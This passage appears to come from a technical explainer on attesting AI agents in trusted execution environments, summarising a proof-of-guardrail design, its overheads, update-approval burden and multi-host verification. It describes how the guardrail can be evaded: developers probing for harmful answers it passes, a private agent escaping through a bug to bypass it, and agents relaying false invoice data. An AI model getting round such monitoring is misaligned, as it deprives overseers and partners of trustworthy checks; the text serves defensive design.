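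Companies often refuse to show partners their agents' code and prompts. A partner that receives only a hash can tell whether the software has changed, but not what it does. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) offer a compromise in which the agent stays private and the program that checks its work is public.

The public program contains a guardrail, a filter that looks for unsafe or false answers. The TEE measures this program as it starts, and the developer then loads the private agent into it as data. For each answer, the program runs the guardrail and requests a quote that includes

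H(user's request, agent's answer)

The user checks that the measurement matches the published guardrail and that the hash matches the conversation. These checks show that the guardrail ran on this exchange, and they do not reveal the agent.

Jin and colleagues built the system for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. Generating answers and running the guardrail took 25% to 38% longer than on an ordinary server. Each quote took another 98 milliseconds to produce and 5 to verify. The machine cost 19.2 cents an hour, compared with about one cent for a small ordinary server that could run the same agent, mainly because the enclave needs much more memory.

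They warn users not to treat the result as proof of safety, for several reasons:

- **The guardrail makes mistakes.** Llama Guard 3, one of the two they tested, caught only 54% of unsafe content.
- **The developer can work around it.** Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can look for harmful answers that it lets through.
- **The private agent may escape.** The TEE does not measure the agent, so a bug in the public program could let it run commands and bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest allowing only prompts, and no executable code, in the private part.
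- **Outside services remain outside.** In the experiments, both the agent's language model and Llama Guard ran on other companies' servers. The quote can show that the program contacted a service, but not which model the service ran.

The developer can also read the conversations in this design, so the proof offers users no privacy from the developer.

A company could ask for such a proof before accepting answers from a supplier's agent. The proof would show that a known filter had approved an answer, which is more than the hash of a secret program shows, but it would not show that the answer was true. Otsuka and colleagues note that the same model can produce different outputs from the same input, so confirming an agent's identity does not establish how it will behave. An approved agent that reads a false invoice can pass on the false figure in a correctly signed message. The recipient should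 therefore check important facts against other sources, and treat instructions in a message as untrusted whatever the attestation quote shows.

### Keeping approvals up to date

When Jin and colleagues changed one line of the guardrail's code, its measurement no longer matched the reference value. A legitimate update also changes the measurement, so each partner has to decide whether to accept the new reference value.

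If eight organisations all deal with one another and each updates its agent twice a month, they need

8 × 7 × 2 = 112 approvals a month

Until a partner approves an agent's new version, the agent either stops working with that partner or keeps running the old software, with any bugs the update was meant to fix. Measuring the system prompt adds to the approval work, because companies may change prompts more often than code.

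ATI's released software largely avoids this burden because the caller's organisation writes the approved values into the token, and the partner accepts whatever that organisation has approved. As a compromise, organisations could measure a small, stable program that enforces the important rules and let the agent inside it change freely, as Jin and colleagues do. This requires fewer approvals, but the partners learn less about the agent.

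### How many organisations should run the agent

Each extra host of a secret adds risk, as the section on TEE.fail explained, but also makes a false result easier to catch. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, one honest host is enough to expose a wrong answer if the hosts compare results.

Suppose each host has an independent 5% chance of being compromised. A false result goes unnoticed only if every host is compromised and returns that same result.

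| Number of hosts | Chance that all are compromised | Chance that at least one is compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 14.3% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

The middle column shows the maximum risk of an unnoticed false result, and the last column shows the risk to a shared secret. The chances of compromise at different hosts are unlikely to be fully independent in practice, because hosts that use the same processor can share a flaw, and a government can order several companies in its territory to hand over data.

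Comparing results is also harder for agents than for ordinary programs, because two honest copies of a language model may word their answers differently. The hosts could instead compare a specific decision, such as whether to approve a payment. Secure multi-party computation would split a secret among the hosts so that none holds a full copy, but it is too slow for a large language model. Organisations can keep the private model and data at one well-guarded host and have the others repeat only the calculations that need no secrets, such as checking the total on an invoice.
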